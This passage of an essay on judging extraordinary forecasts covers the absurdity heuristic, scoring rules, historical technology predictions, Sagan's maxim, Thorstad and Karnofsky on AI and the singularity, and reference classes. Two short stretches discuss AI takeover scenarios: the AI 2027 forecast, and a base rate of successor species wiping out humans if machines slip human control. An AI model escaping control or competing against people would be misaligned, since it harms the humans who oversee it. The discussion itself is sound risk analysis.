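More detail can make an outcome seem less likely. In thirteen experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people gave an outcome a lower probability after learning the probabilities of the separate pathways to it. If an outcome can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 3 per cent, its total probability is 30 per cent. But a reader who sees "3 per cent" ten times may think the outcome hardly ever happens.

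Forecasters can influence an estimate by how they divide up the same problem. Suppose someone never gives any step more than a 99 per cent chance, or any route less than 1 per cent. If a critic divides a forecast into 100 independent steps that must all succeed, the forecast gets at most a 37 per cent chance. If an enthusiast instead lists 100 independent routes to the same outcome, it gets at least 63 per cent.

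A missing branch, meaning a possibility nobody has listed, can mislead both sceptics and enthusiasts. A sceptic who has found problems with all four of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence may give too little weight to a fifth that nobody has described. An enthusiast who has answered four objections can likewise give too little weight to obstacles that nobody has raised.

### The absurdity heuristic

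In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky discusses the *absurdity heuristic*, the rule of thumb that what sounds wildly untypical is improbable. It usually works, since eggs don't unscramble themselves and water doesn't flow uphill. Yudkowsky suspects that people are especially sensitive to absurdity when it might ruin a plan or mean that somebody is cheating them. For example, they react differently to a man who says he saw a little blue man in the street than to one who wants their wallets in exchange for a pot of gold that the little blue man will bring.

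This may help explain why people can object so strongly to forecasts about technology, which often come from someone selling something. In 1913, prosecutors charged the radio pioneer Lee de Forest with fraud for selling shares in a telephone company, citing his "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years. In 1915, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

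Yudkowsky describes three conditions under which the heuristic fails. One is that people have a calculation that should override it. A helium balloon looks as if it is falling upwards, but anyone who knows the densities of helium and air can work out that it should rise. Another is that people ignore other abstract information, such as a study's results, because it conflicts with a familiar rule. His example is research that he takes to show that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which people reject because medicine is supposed to cure.

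The heuristic also fails when the surface features it relies on change. This condition matters most for distant forecasts, because people often have no calculation or study to settle the matter. Yudkowsky says the future is "usually 'absurd'" because its surface rules change over periods of fifty years.

One reader replied that it is far from obvious which features of the world are stable, and for how long. A visitor from 1970 might be astonished to see everyone in a restaurant looking at their phones, but would recognise the menu, the waiter and the bill. The heuristic should therefore do worse on some subjects than on others, but Yudkowsky doesn't measure how much worse.

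He still thinks some things cannot happen. As far as anyone knows, he says, none of the twentieth century's surprises violated the law of conservation of energy, which scientists already knew in 1850. A reader pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the law as people understood it in 1850, and that physicists saved it by counting mass as a form of energy. Even so, a forecaster back then would have done much better to rely on that law than on the feeling of absurdity.

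Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy". Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is highest when someone gives every possible answer the same probability, such as 50 per cent each for yes and no. He means that people would have predicted the future better by answering "I don't know" than by rejecting what sounded absurd.

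A reader objected that this judges the heuristic by a selected sample, because it counts the absurd-sounding things that happened and leaves out the ones that didn't. The sample includes De Forest's telephone but not the infinite population predicted for 2026. The same reader recalled a 1900 list of predictions for the twentieth century, perhaps half of which had come true or very close to it. This is only one list, recalled from memory, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

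He later explained that people use "absurd" in two ways. It can mean that a forecast sounds implausible on the surface, which he thinks is some evidence against it. It can also mean that the forecast has almost no chance of coming true, say less than 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He agreed with Yudkowsky that surface implausibility alone can never justify such a low probability for a distant forecast. Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings without noticing.

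### Where to stop checking

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a limited use of the heuristic. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi project that included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly because it was absurd. When a reader suggested this was a bias, he replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that every argument depends on a judgement of absurdity somewhere. He could have calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, but this assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could then have checked what their other projects cost, but he would still have had to assume they weren't hiding some amazing building technique. Eventually he would have stopped because the next possibility seemed too silly to check.

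He is right that nobody can check everything, but a man who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into people isn't checking either. Alexander admits that he has no complete answer to this. Among other things, he suggests making predictions and keeping score. If things that someone calls 1 per cent likely happen a third of the time, she is dismissing ideas too early. This is good advice, but it is easier to follow for elections and football than for the year 2150, because she needs results to learn from.

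He also suggests asking why an idea has come up. Nobody needs to think for long about whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because there was no reason to pick that number. Neom deserved some thought because a government was planning to spend 500 billion dollars on it. The hardware trend and the reasoning about machines that design machines are likewise reasons to consider a forecast like Vinge's, though they don't make it true.

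### The cost of saying 1 per cent

Whether the heuristic has done worse than "I don't know" depends on how confident people are when they use it. A *scoring rule* grades forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result. Her total score is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, so we can compare forecasters by their products.

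Suppose ten forecasts sound absurd and one of them comes true. A woman gave each of them a 1 per cent chance, so she gave 0.01 to the one that happened and 0.99 to the failure of each of the others. Her product is

0.01 × 0.99^9 = 0.0091.

A man who gave each of them 10 per cent gets

0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.0387,

which is more than four times as high. She lost a factor of ten on the forecast that came true, and her greater confidence about the other nine gained her back a factor of only 2.4. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post used the same figures to argue that calling something absurd is a very strong bet, which feels safe because it usually pays off.

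But someone who gave each forecast 50 per cent would score 0.5^10, or 0.00098. The woman scored about nine times better, even though absurd-sounding forecasts came true ten times as often as she expected. The heuristic would do worse than these maximum-entropy guesses only if she were wrong more often or more confident.

| Probability given to each absurd-sounding forecast | How many in 100 must come true for "50 per cent" to score better |
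| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| Zero | 1 |

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore correct about people who say "absurd" and mean "impossible", since a single surprise ruins their score. It is probably wrong about people who mean "unlikely". If they give each absurd-sounding forecast a 1 per cent chance, about one in seven would have to come true for the claim to hold, which is hard to believe given how easy such forecasts are to invent.

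"I don't know" doesn't always mean 50 per cent. If ten people each name a different city as the capital of a future world state, they can't all have an even chance of being right. Somebody who knew nothing would have to divide 100 per cent among the ten cities, all other cities, and the possibility that there will be no world state, so a low figure isn't always a sign of prejudice.

### A reassurance from 1940

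In *Don't Worry*, the researcher Anders Sandberg discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article called "Don't Worry—it Can't Happen". Physicists had found that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms, and the press had begun to ask whether samples in Columbia University's laboratories might blow up New York. The article described a French experiment in which the chain reaction died out because most of the neutrons were too fast to split more atoms. The experimenters warned that this result might hold only for their set-up, a large mass of uranium under water, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

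In December 1942, physicists in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the first atomic bombs followed in 1945. Sandberg explains that engineers can make a reactor by slowing the neutrons with a material called a moderator, or a bomb by using atoms that fast neutrons split easily. The French physicists had learned how uranium behaved in one arrangement, and other researchers looked for different ones.

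Sandberg thinks a failed experiment can support an argument for future safety only if the experiment's conditions can't be changed, the result extends smoothly to other conditions, or the danger depends on the thing that is impossible. The 1940 argument failed because people could change the conditions and the result did not carry over to the new ones. He sees the same weakness in claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself. The comparison is a fair criticism of those claims, but it doesn't show that anyone will make AI reliable enough to improve itself.

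The case is a poor test of the absurdity heuristic, though. The scientists relied on an experiment and mistakenly applied its result too widely. The danger was also not hard to imagine, since, as Sandberg points out, stories about nuclear chain reactions destroying the world had been around since early in the century. He suspects that this made the fear easier to dismiss, because educated writers could laugh at people who believed in a cliché.

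It is also a single article that people now share because it proved so wrong. Another reassurance in the same field, a few years later, proved right. During the war, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reported in 1946 that this was very unlikely, and hundreds of nuclear tests in the atmosphere since then have not done it. A burning atmosphere was at least as frightening to imagine as the bomb, and physicists used calculations to tell the two predictions apart.

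### Counting old forecasts

To avoid selecting only the memorable cases, we can count how many forecasts in a whole list came true. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published such a list in 1967, with 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct.

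A feeling of absurdity would have been little help in telling the good forecasts on the list from the bad. The list included home computers that communicate with the outside world and two-way pocket telephones, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night and human hibernation lasting months or years. A reader in 1967 might well have found all four absurd. The field each forecast came from was a better guide, since computing parts had been getting steadily cheaper and nothing similar was happening with hibernation.

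Kahn and Wiener's confidence also hurt their overall score. If "very likely" means 90 per cent, then under the logarithmic rule a forecaster does worse than someone who always says "50 per cent" (maximum entropy) once 27 out of 100 forecasts fail. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed, so they did worse than maximum entropy on the whole list, as Yudkowsky says the people who reject such forecasts do. On computers and communications, where about 20 in 100 of their forecasts were wrong, they did better than maximum entropy.

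In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference between fields. They checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. Many of the forecasts came from people who knew the military's plans, and an army can make a forecast come true by funding the technology, so the result may not apply to less organised fields.

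Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best, with about half of his clear predictions correct, and Heinlein did much worse. All three imagined the future for a living, so skill at imagining it can't fully explain the difference in accuracy.

Even complete lists like these contain only what the forecasters thought worth predicting, so they can't show how often something happened that nobody had listed. The scorers also graded whether forecasts came true, not how strange they sounded when they were new. To test the absurdity heuristic properly, somebody would have to ask people today how absurd a large number of forecasts sound, record the answers, and check in thirty years which forecasts came true.

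Getting half of the forecasts right is still a lot better than the heuristic's defenders might expect, because most precise predictions made at random about the next thirty years would be wrong. Forecasters who know a subject can evidently pick out likely developments, including some that sound strange to other people. But these forecasts were of particular inventions and abilities on the way to a world run by minds greater than the forecasters' own. A good record of predicting things like pocket telephones is only weak evidence that the same people could describe that world.

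### Errors in both directions about AI

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to grade because many forecasters stated probabilities or dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Participants estimated, among other things, the chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent and the AI experts at about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

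A single surprise doesn't show that 2 per cent was too low, since one in fifty events given that probability should happen. But the institute has found that experts also underestimated progress on other benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. These errors are not independent, because the same improvements in AI raise scores on many tests at once. They still suggest that the forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was, and that the superforecasters, who are good at avoiding excitement, made larger errors than the AI experts did.

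The opposite error appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, often month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Many readers thought it absurd. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that progress on the things they could measure had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, a development predicted for 24 months after publication would take 36 months.

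Forecasters who grade their own work may be too generous, but here they concluded that their forecast had been too fast, which makes the result easier to believe. The result doesn't support readers who dismissed the scenario as absurd, since a delay of a year is very different from an event that never happens. It doesn't yet support the scenario's later stages either. The forecasters could grade only the first months of the approach, when AI systems were still helping people with their research, and the faster progress they predict depends on machines doing most of that work themselves.

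## Whether extraordinary forecasts need extraordinary evidence

Critics who want a firmer rule than whether a forecast feels absurd often quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in 1979 that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Sagan was discussing levitation, visits by alien spacecraft, and the claim that razor blades stay sharp longer inside a pyramid. He never defined "extraordinary", and people have since used the maxim against almost anything they find hard to believe, including forecasts like Vinge's.

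### From miracles to odds

Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the maxim to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In 1748, the philosopher David Hume considered a report that a piece of lead had stayed in the air after somebody let go of it. People have seen lead fall innumerable times, so the evidence for the report has to outweigh all that experience. Deming takes this to be a matter of counting, so that if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish the miracle.

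The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea a probabilistic form in 1812. He imagined an urn with 999,999 white balls and one black one. Drawing the black ball would be extraordinary, and he wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proofs it needs.

By Bayes' rule, evidence raises a claim to an even chance when its likelihood ratio equals the prior odds against the claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A claim with a prior of 10 per cent needs a ratio of 9, and a claim with a prior of one in a million needs a ratio of 999,999. "Extraordinary evidence" therefore means evidence with a very high likelihood ratio.

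Ordinary-looking evidence can meet this standard. Suppose the million balls have different numbers, and a witness who reads 99 balls in 100 correctly says that number 417,203 was drawn. The prior probability of that was one in a million, but we should be 99 per cent sure she is right, because if another ball had been drawn, she would have had to misread it as 417,203 rather than as any other wrong number. But if she says she saw Laplace's one black ball, and she mistakes white for black one time in a hundred, the likelihood ratio is only 99, and the chance that the ball was black is about 1 in 10,000.

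This is also why Hume's rule, as Deming reads it, can't be right. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007), a blog post defending the maxim, bases it on two premises: people already know a good deal, and some evidence is better than other evidence. Film of the lead hovering from three hostile laboratories would be better evidence than a thousand stories from people who had been drinking.

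### What makes a claim extraordinary

A claim can seem extraordinary because it describes something rare, conflicts with well-tested laws, or is strange. Deming accepts only a version of the second reason. He considers a claim extraordinary if a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts it, not merely because it is new or unpopular. The fact that dropped stones fall was never good evidence against aeroplanes, because stones have no wings or engines.

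Marcello Truzzi, who had demanded "extraordinary proof" a few years before Sagan's book, defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, but what people expect depends on where they have lived. Deming points out that someone who has spent his whole life in the tropics might think water turning solid violates the laws of nature. Strangeness can be a rough sign that something is rare or contradicts a law of nature, but once we have estimated how rare it is and checked it against those laws, its strangeness is no further reason to lower the prior.

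Deming is too quick to reject Laplace's kind of rarity, though. He objects that scientists don't know what is in the urn, but often they know roughly, and so does everybody else. If a woman says her new company will be the next Google, nobody needs a law of nature to doubt her, because hardly any of the many companies started before hers became anything like Google.

He also asks for too close a match between old cases and the new one. On his account, if the apparatus in a cold fusion experiment differs in even one respect from those that failed, the earlier failures no longer count and a single success makes the score "one-to-zero". By that standard, past failures wouldn't count against any new design for a perpetual motion machine. A better test is whether the reason for the earlier failures still applies. An engine and wings can keep a heavy object in the air, but a perpetual motion machine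 with rearranged magnets is still subject to the conservation of energy.

A forecast deserves a low prior if events like it are rare or if it conflicts with something well tested. People disagree about whether thinking machines conflict with anything well tested, as Penrose's and Searle's arguments show. Most of the debate about the prior is therefore about rarity, especially how often very fast growth lasts.

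### Thorstad on runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies the maxim to a strong version of the forecast, in which machines improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. In a footnote, he defines "extraordinary" as having a low prior. He doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. His reasons don't depend on whether anyone can picture the result.

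In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. By comparison, something growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even something that doubles every two years takes 20. Thorstad thinks a claim of growth like that in Bostrom's model needs many excellent reasons, especially since world population also once seemed to be on a curve towards infinity.

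One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who looked for them.

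In the online discussion of a summary by Harris, a reader replied that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that machines can do most of the work and the economy can keep producing more machines. The outcome depends on whether the work gets harder faster than the machines get better. Suppose machines take twelve months to double their research ability, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Because the machines are now twice as able, the second doubling takes nine months, and they finish ten doublings in less than four years. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes fifteen months and all ten take 33 years.

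According to Thorstad's figures, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Over about 21 doublings, that means each took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If machines had been doing the research, and each doubling had made them at least 14 per cent better at it, progress need not have slowed.

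A defender of Thorstad's paper answered that it doesn't treat diminishing returns as decisive, since anyone can offset them by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. But that assumption needs an argument, and Thorstad has a separate reason to doubt it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

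But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, which is used for chess and Go, a 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a program's expected score to a given opponent's by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by that ratio. Thorstad is right that people who predict a thousandfold rise in intelligence should explain what they are measuring, but he should do the same when he claims that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware.

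He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process is at most ten times faster. Critics in the same discussion replied that intelligent systems find ways round bottlenecks, for example by developing methods that need less data, and that bottlenecks did not prevent superhuman chess programs. Chess is an easy case, because a program can practise against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world, while a better chip may need a new factory. Even so, a bottleneck that limited research to ten times its current speed would rule out Bostrom's curve but still allow a decade of progress in a year.

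Physical limits must stop the growth eventually. Thorstad mentions overheating circuits, factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors only ten times as wide as an atom. One critic answered that humans are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design anything smarter than themselves, so much greater intelligence may be possible. This is a reasonable guess, since humans are the only species to have tried, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could reach that intelligence.

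Thorstad then examines the evidence that supporters offer for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent designs. He compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of a field, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

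Bostrom's model of hyperbolic growth depends on machines becoming easier to improve as they become more intelligent. He supported this by supposing that computer capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But the effort to improve chips rose eighteenfold, so if anything, the record suggests that improvement became harder.

These criticisms do a lot of damage to the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom, but less to weaker forecasts. One participant in the discussion defined a singularity as the world economy growing more than tenfold in ten years, or about 26 per cent a year. This is far beyond anything the world economy has done, but it doesn't require machines to surpass us as we surpass mice, and it certainly doesn't require infinity. The prior for it should be higher, and the evidence needed correspondingly weaker. (The paper's defender replied that growth which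 is merely fast is not the accelerating growth that Thorstad was criticising.)

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, argues that extraordinary forecasts need less evidence than they seem to. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Roodman built his model, and at first he too found such forecasts "too wild". By "transformative AI" he means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular by automating scientific and technological research. He puts the chance of it at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

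He thinks that people who call a claim too wild usually have some simple comparison in mind that makes it look unlikely, such as all the other companies that people said would be the next Google. So he looks for the comparisons behind this reaction and works out what prior each would justify.

The objection that once troubled him most is to his further claim that this may be the most important century in history, which he gives a 15 to 30 per cent chance. Only one century can be the most important, and human history may span 100,000 of them, past and future. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior probability that ours is the most important falls below one in ten million.

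Karnofsky replies that the centuries differ, since for most of the past there were few people and hardly any technological progress. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of founding a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next hundred centuries, then the chance of it happening in any one of them is about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own figure. To get from 1 in 1,000 to between 15 and 30 per cent, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430.

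For the narrower claim that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date, he relies on a report that uses almost no information about AI except how long people have been trying to build it and how much they have invested. Its approach grew out of an old puzzle: what is the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far? In the simplest solution, after N failures in a row the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts is

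n/(N + n + 1).

By 2021, researchers had been trying for about 65 years, so the chance of success in the following fifteen years would be 15/81, or about 19 per cent. If they had been trying for 10,000 years, it would be 0.15 per cent. This formula is too generous, because it gives the first year an even chance of success. The report's best guesses are lower, at 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100.

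Karnofsky needs a likelihood ratio of only 8 to get from 20 per cent to his two-thirds. Reaching 50 per cent by 2060 takes a ratio of about 7. Ordinary evidence about the progress of a technology could well be that strong. His larger claim about the most important century needs far stronger evidence, because it also covers what the machines do to the world afterwards.

People also object that enthusiasts have been announcing thinking machines for decades, as Platt reminded Vinge. According to Karnofsky, fewer forecasts have failed than this suggests. Expectations were highest between 1956 and 1973. In the early 1980s, the excitement was more about commercial programs for narrow purposes than about machines as intelligent as people.

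He is also wary of any rule that would lead people who really did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Lottery winners who haven't checked their tickets should think they have almost certainly lost, even though they would be wrong. The rule would be bad only if it led them to keep thinking so after they had checked.

### Eight thousand years of normal growth

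A sceptic may still feel that steady growth is the natural assumption and that anyone who predicts something else has to prove it. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, tries to show that steady growth leads somewhere strange as well. If the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it will be

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and even at the speed of light nobody could get beyond it in that time. Every atom would have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy.

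Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* responds to some readers' objection that value doesn't have to come from matter, since people can keep finding better uses for what they have. A novel is worth more than its paper, but exponential growth soon uses up such gains. If ingenuity made every atom a million times as valuable, 2 per cent growth could continue for only about 700 more years.

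Others accepted the calculation and asked why it should matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky sums up their reaction as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess". He answers that he tries to imagine himself as an observer billions of years old, to whom the present rate of growth has only just begun. This may help people see how unusual the last two centuries have been, but it doesn't help them estimate the chance of a great change by 2100. Growth at today's rate could continue for another 82 centuries. If it were equally likely to end in any of them, the chance of it ending in this one would be 1.2 per cent.

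The 8,200 years are only an upper limit, like the date in the population equation, and growth could end much sooner. The calculation also doesn't show how growth will end. Karnofsky lists three possibilities: growth could slow and stop, explode until it reaches physical limits, or collapse in a catastrophe. The number of atoms in the galaxy is equally compatible with all three, so it can't make an explosion more likely than a gradual slowdown. To argue for an explosion this century, he has to rely on other evidence, such as the long-run acceleration in Roodman's figures.

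The calculation undermines one argument for a very low prior. Over 10,000 years, there is no ordinary future. Even if growth gradually stopped, people would live in a world unlike any since the industrial revolution. So someone who rejects a forecast for the distant future only because it departs from steady growth would have to reject all the alternatives too.

### Two base rates for human extinction

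A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone takes a starting frequency, or base rate, and the choice of class can determine the answer. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Scott Alexander gives two base rates for the chance that machines more intelligent than people would wipe us out. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0 per cent. But he says that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times and was wiped out by it each time, which suggests a rate near 100 per cent.

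Both counts are less reliable than they look. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so any list of past inventions will show none that did. Alexander's list of species is also imprecise, because a species that gradually evolves into another hasn't been killed by it, and the causes of most early human extinctions are uncertain.

Even if both counts were accurate, small samples couldn't justify 0 or 100 per cent. By the formula used for the sunrise, no disasters in a hundred cases gives the next case about a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and twelve in twelve gives it about 93 per cent. A woman who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that inventions are the right comparison, and a 10 per cent chance that successor species are, should put the probability of disaster at about 10 per cent. Nine-tenths of that figure comes from the comparison she thinks is probably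 wrong. Doubling the number of inventions on her list would hardly change the result, which depends mostly on how likely she thinks each comparison is to be right.

Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", a term from the LessWrong forum, where people advise against taking part in it. He thinks anyone who uses a base rate has to argue that it is the right one.

An argument about which comparison to use has to be about causes. Most inventions do nothing until somebody uses them, and people who dislike the results can stop. Early humans competed with their relatives for food and territory, and nobody was in charge of them. If people keep control of intelligent machines, inventions are the better guide. If the machines act on their own and compete with us for resources, successor species are the better guide. But the two sides disagreed from the start about whether people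 will keep control. Base rates are more useful for new companies, because there are many of them and they differ less in ways that matter.

### Claims that only deny a narrow guess

Some forecasters say they have no burden of proof because they aren't really predicting anything. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky calls such a claim an "antiprediction", meaning one that sounds bold but only denies a narrow guess that people make out of habit. He gives the example of a man who thought his chance of winning the lottery was fifty-fifty, since either he would win or he wouldn't. If someone told this man he wouldn't win, he might take it as a confident forecast, but that person would only be counting the millions of other combinations.

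Yudkowsky also predicts that aliens won't look like humans. A body with two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand is only one of a huge number of possible body plans, though many aliens on television have it. A person can predict that aliens will look different without guessing what they look like.

The label "extraordinary" is easy to misuse because it depends on how someone measures the range of possible answers. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine might go from less than human to more than human intelligence in under a week. He argues that this is less startling than it sounds, because a week is 10^49 Planck intervals, the tiny units of time that physicists derive from the constants of nature. The times that people find natural are not special on a scale that runs from one Planck interval to the age of the universe, with each step ten times as long as the last.

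On that scale, "less than a week" covers about 80 per cent of the range. But more than half of the range consists of times too short for a computer of the day to carry out a single operation. If someone instead spreads the probability evenly over the next thousand years, "less than a week" gets about 1 chance in 50,000. Nothing about computers favours either scale, so the result depends entirely on which one the forecaster picks. (Yudkowsky himself called this version of the argument "pretty naive".)

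The lottery is different because its machine makes every combination equally likely, and no such process produces minds or technologies. When Yudkowsky predicted that aliens would have no sense of humour, on the grounds that humour occupies a tiny part of the space of possible minds, one reader asked how anyone could learn from an imaginary space of attributes which minds are really possible. Another suggested that some human traits might be common because they are useful. If so, finding a trait in humans is a reason to expect it elsewhere.

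A true antiprediction also has to leave open what will happen instead, as "The year 2200 will not be just like today with faster phones" does. "Machines will kill everyone within a week of surpassing us" names one particular outcome, so it needs its own evidence. Sceptics can misuse the label too. "There will be no singularity in 2045" only denies a narrow guess, but "there will never be a singularity" is a claim about all of future history.

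### Doubt about the argument itself

Once people have chosen a model or a reference class, they sometimes arrive at extremely small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should simply adopt such a figure. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really calculating its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

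P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. She thinks the catastrophe would be very unlikely even then, and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case too. Her overall probability is

10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6,

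or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe does happen, it will almost certainly be because the argument was wrong, and not because something with a chance of one in a billion occurred.

A lower calculated probability would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of probabilities below 10^−40. The table shows the effect of changing only the calculated figure while the reader's doubts about the argument stay the same.

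| Calculated probability of catastrophe | Overall probability, in millionths |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1.999 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1.000 |
| Zero | 1.000 |

Her 1 in 1,000 for a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, which put one risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, far more than the risk it was supposed to measure.

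The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions at similar energies had never destroyed the earth, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The same problem affects the count of past inventions. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw after the accelerator had been running for five years, and the estimated risk was still tiny when they corrected for it. Lord Kelvin's error mattered more. He calculated from the earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, which was far too low, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which also heats the earth.

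The best way to reduce this kind of doubt is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion. If three arguments each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva took roughly this approach. Its first argument was that any microscopic black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they could not shed their electric charge either, so any danger would already be evident from natural ones. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense old stars showed that such black holes could not grow quickly enough to matter.

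The correction lowers extremely high probabilities as well as raising extremely low ones, so it applies both to Roodman's calculation that an economic explosion was all but certain and to the tiny prior for the most important century. Suppose someone treats all centuries alike and so gives the present one a one in ten million chance of being the most important. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this approach is mistaken, and would give the present century a one in ten chance if it were, his prior should be about 1 in 1,000. The correction makes little difference to forecasts with moderate probabilities, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

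The formula doesn't turn every remote possibility into a serious one, because a flaw in an argument isn't always a reason to expect the event. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who plays a lottery that may be rigged. If it is, the usual calculation of the odds is wrong, but Bob's chance of winning stays the same, because there is no reason to think that someone rigged it for him rather than for anybody else. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

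## Whether such forecasts are unfalsifiable

Some critics say we can ignore forecasts like Vinge's, without estimating how likely they are, because nobody could ever show them to be wrong. They are borrowing a standard that Popper proposed for scientific theories years before he attacked historicism.

### Popper's criterion and Sagan's dragon

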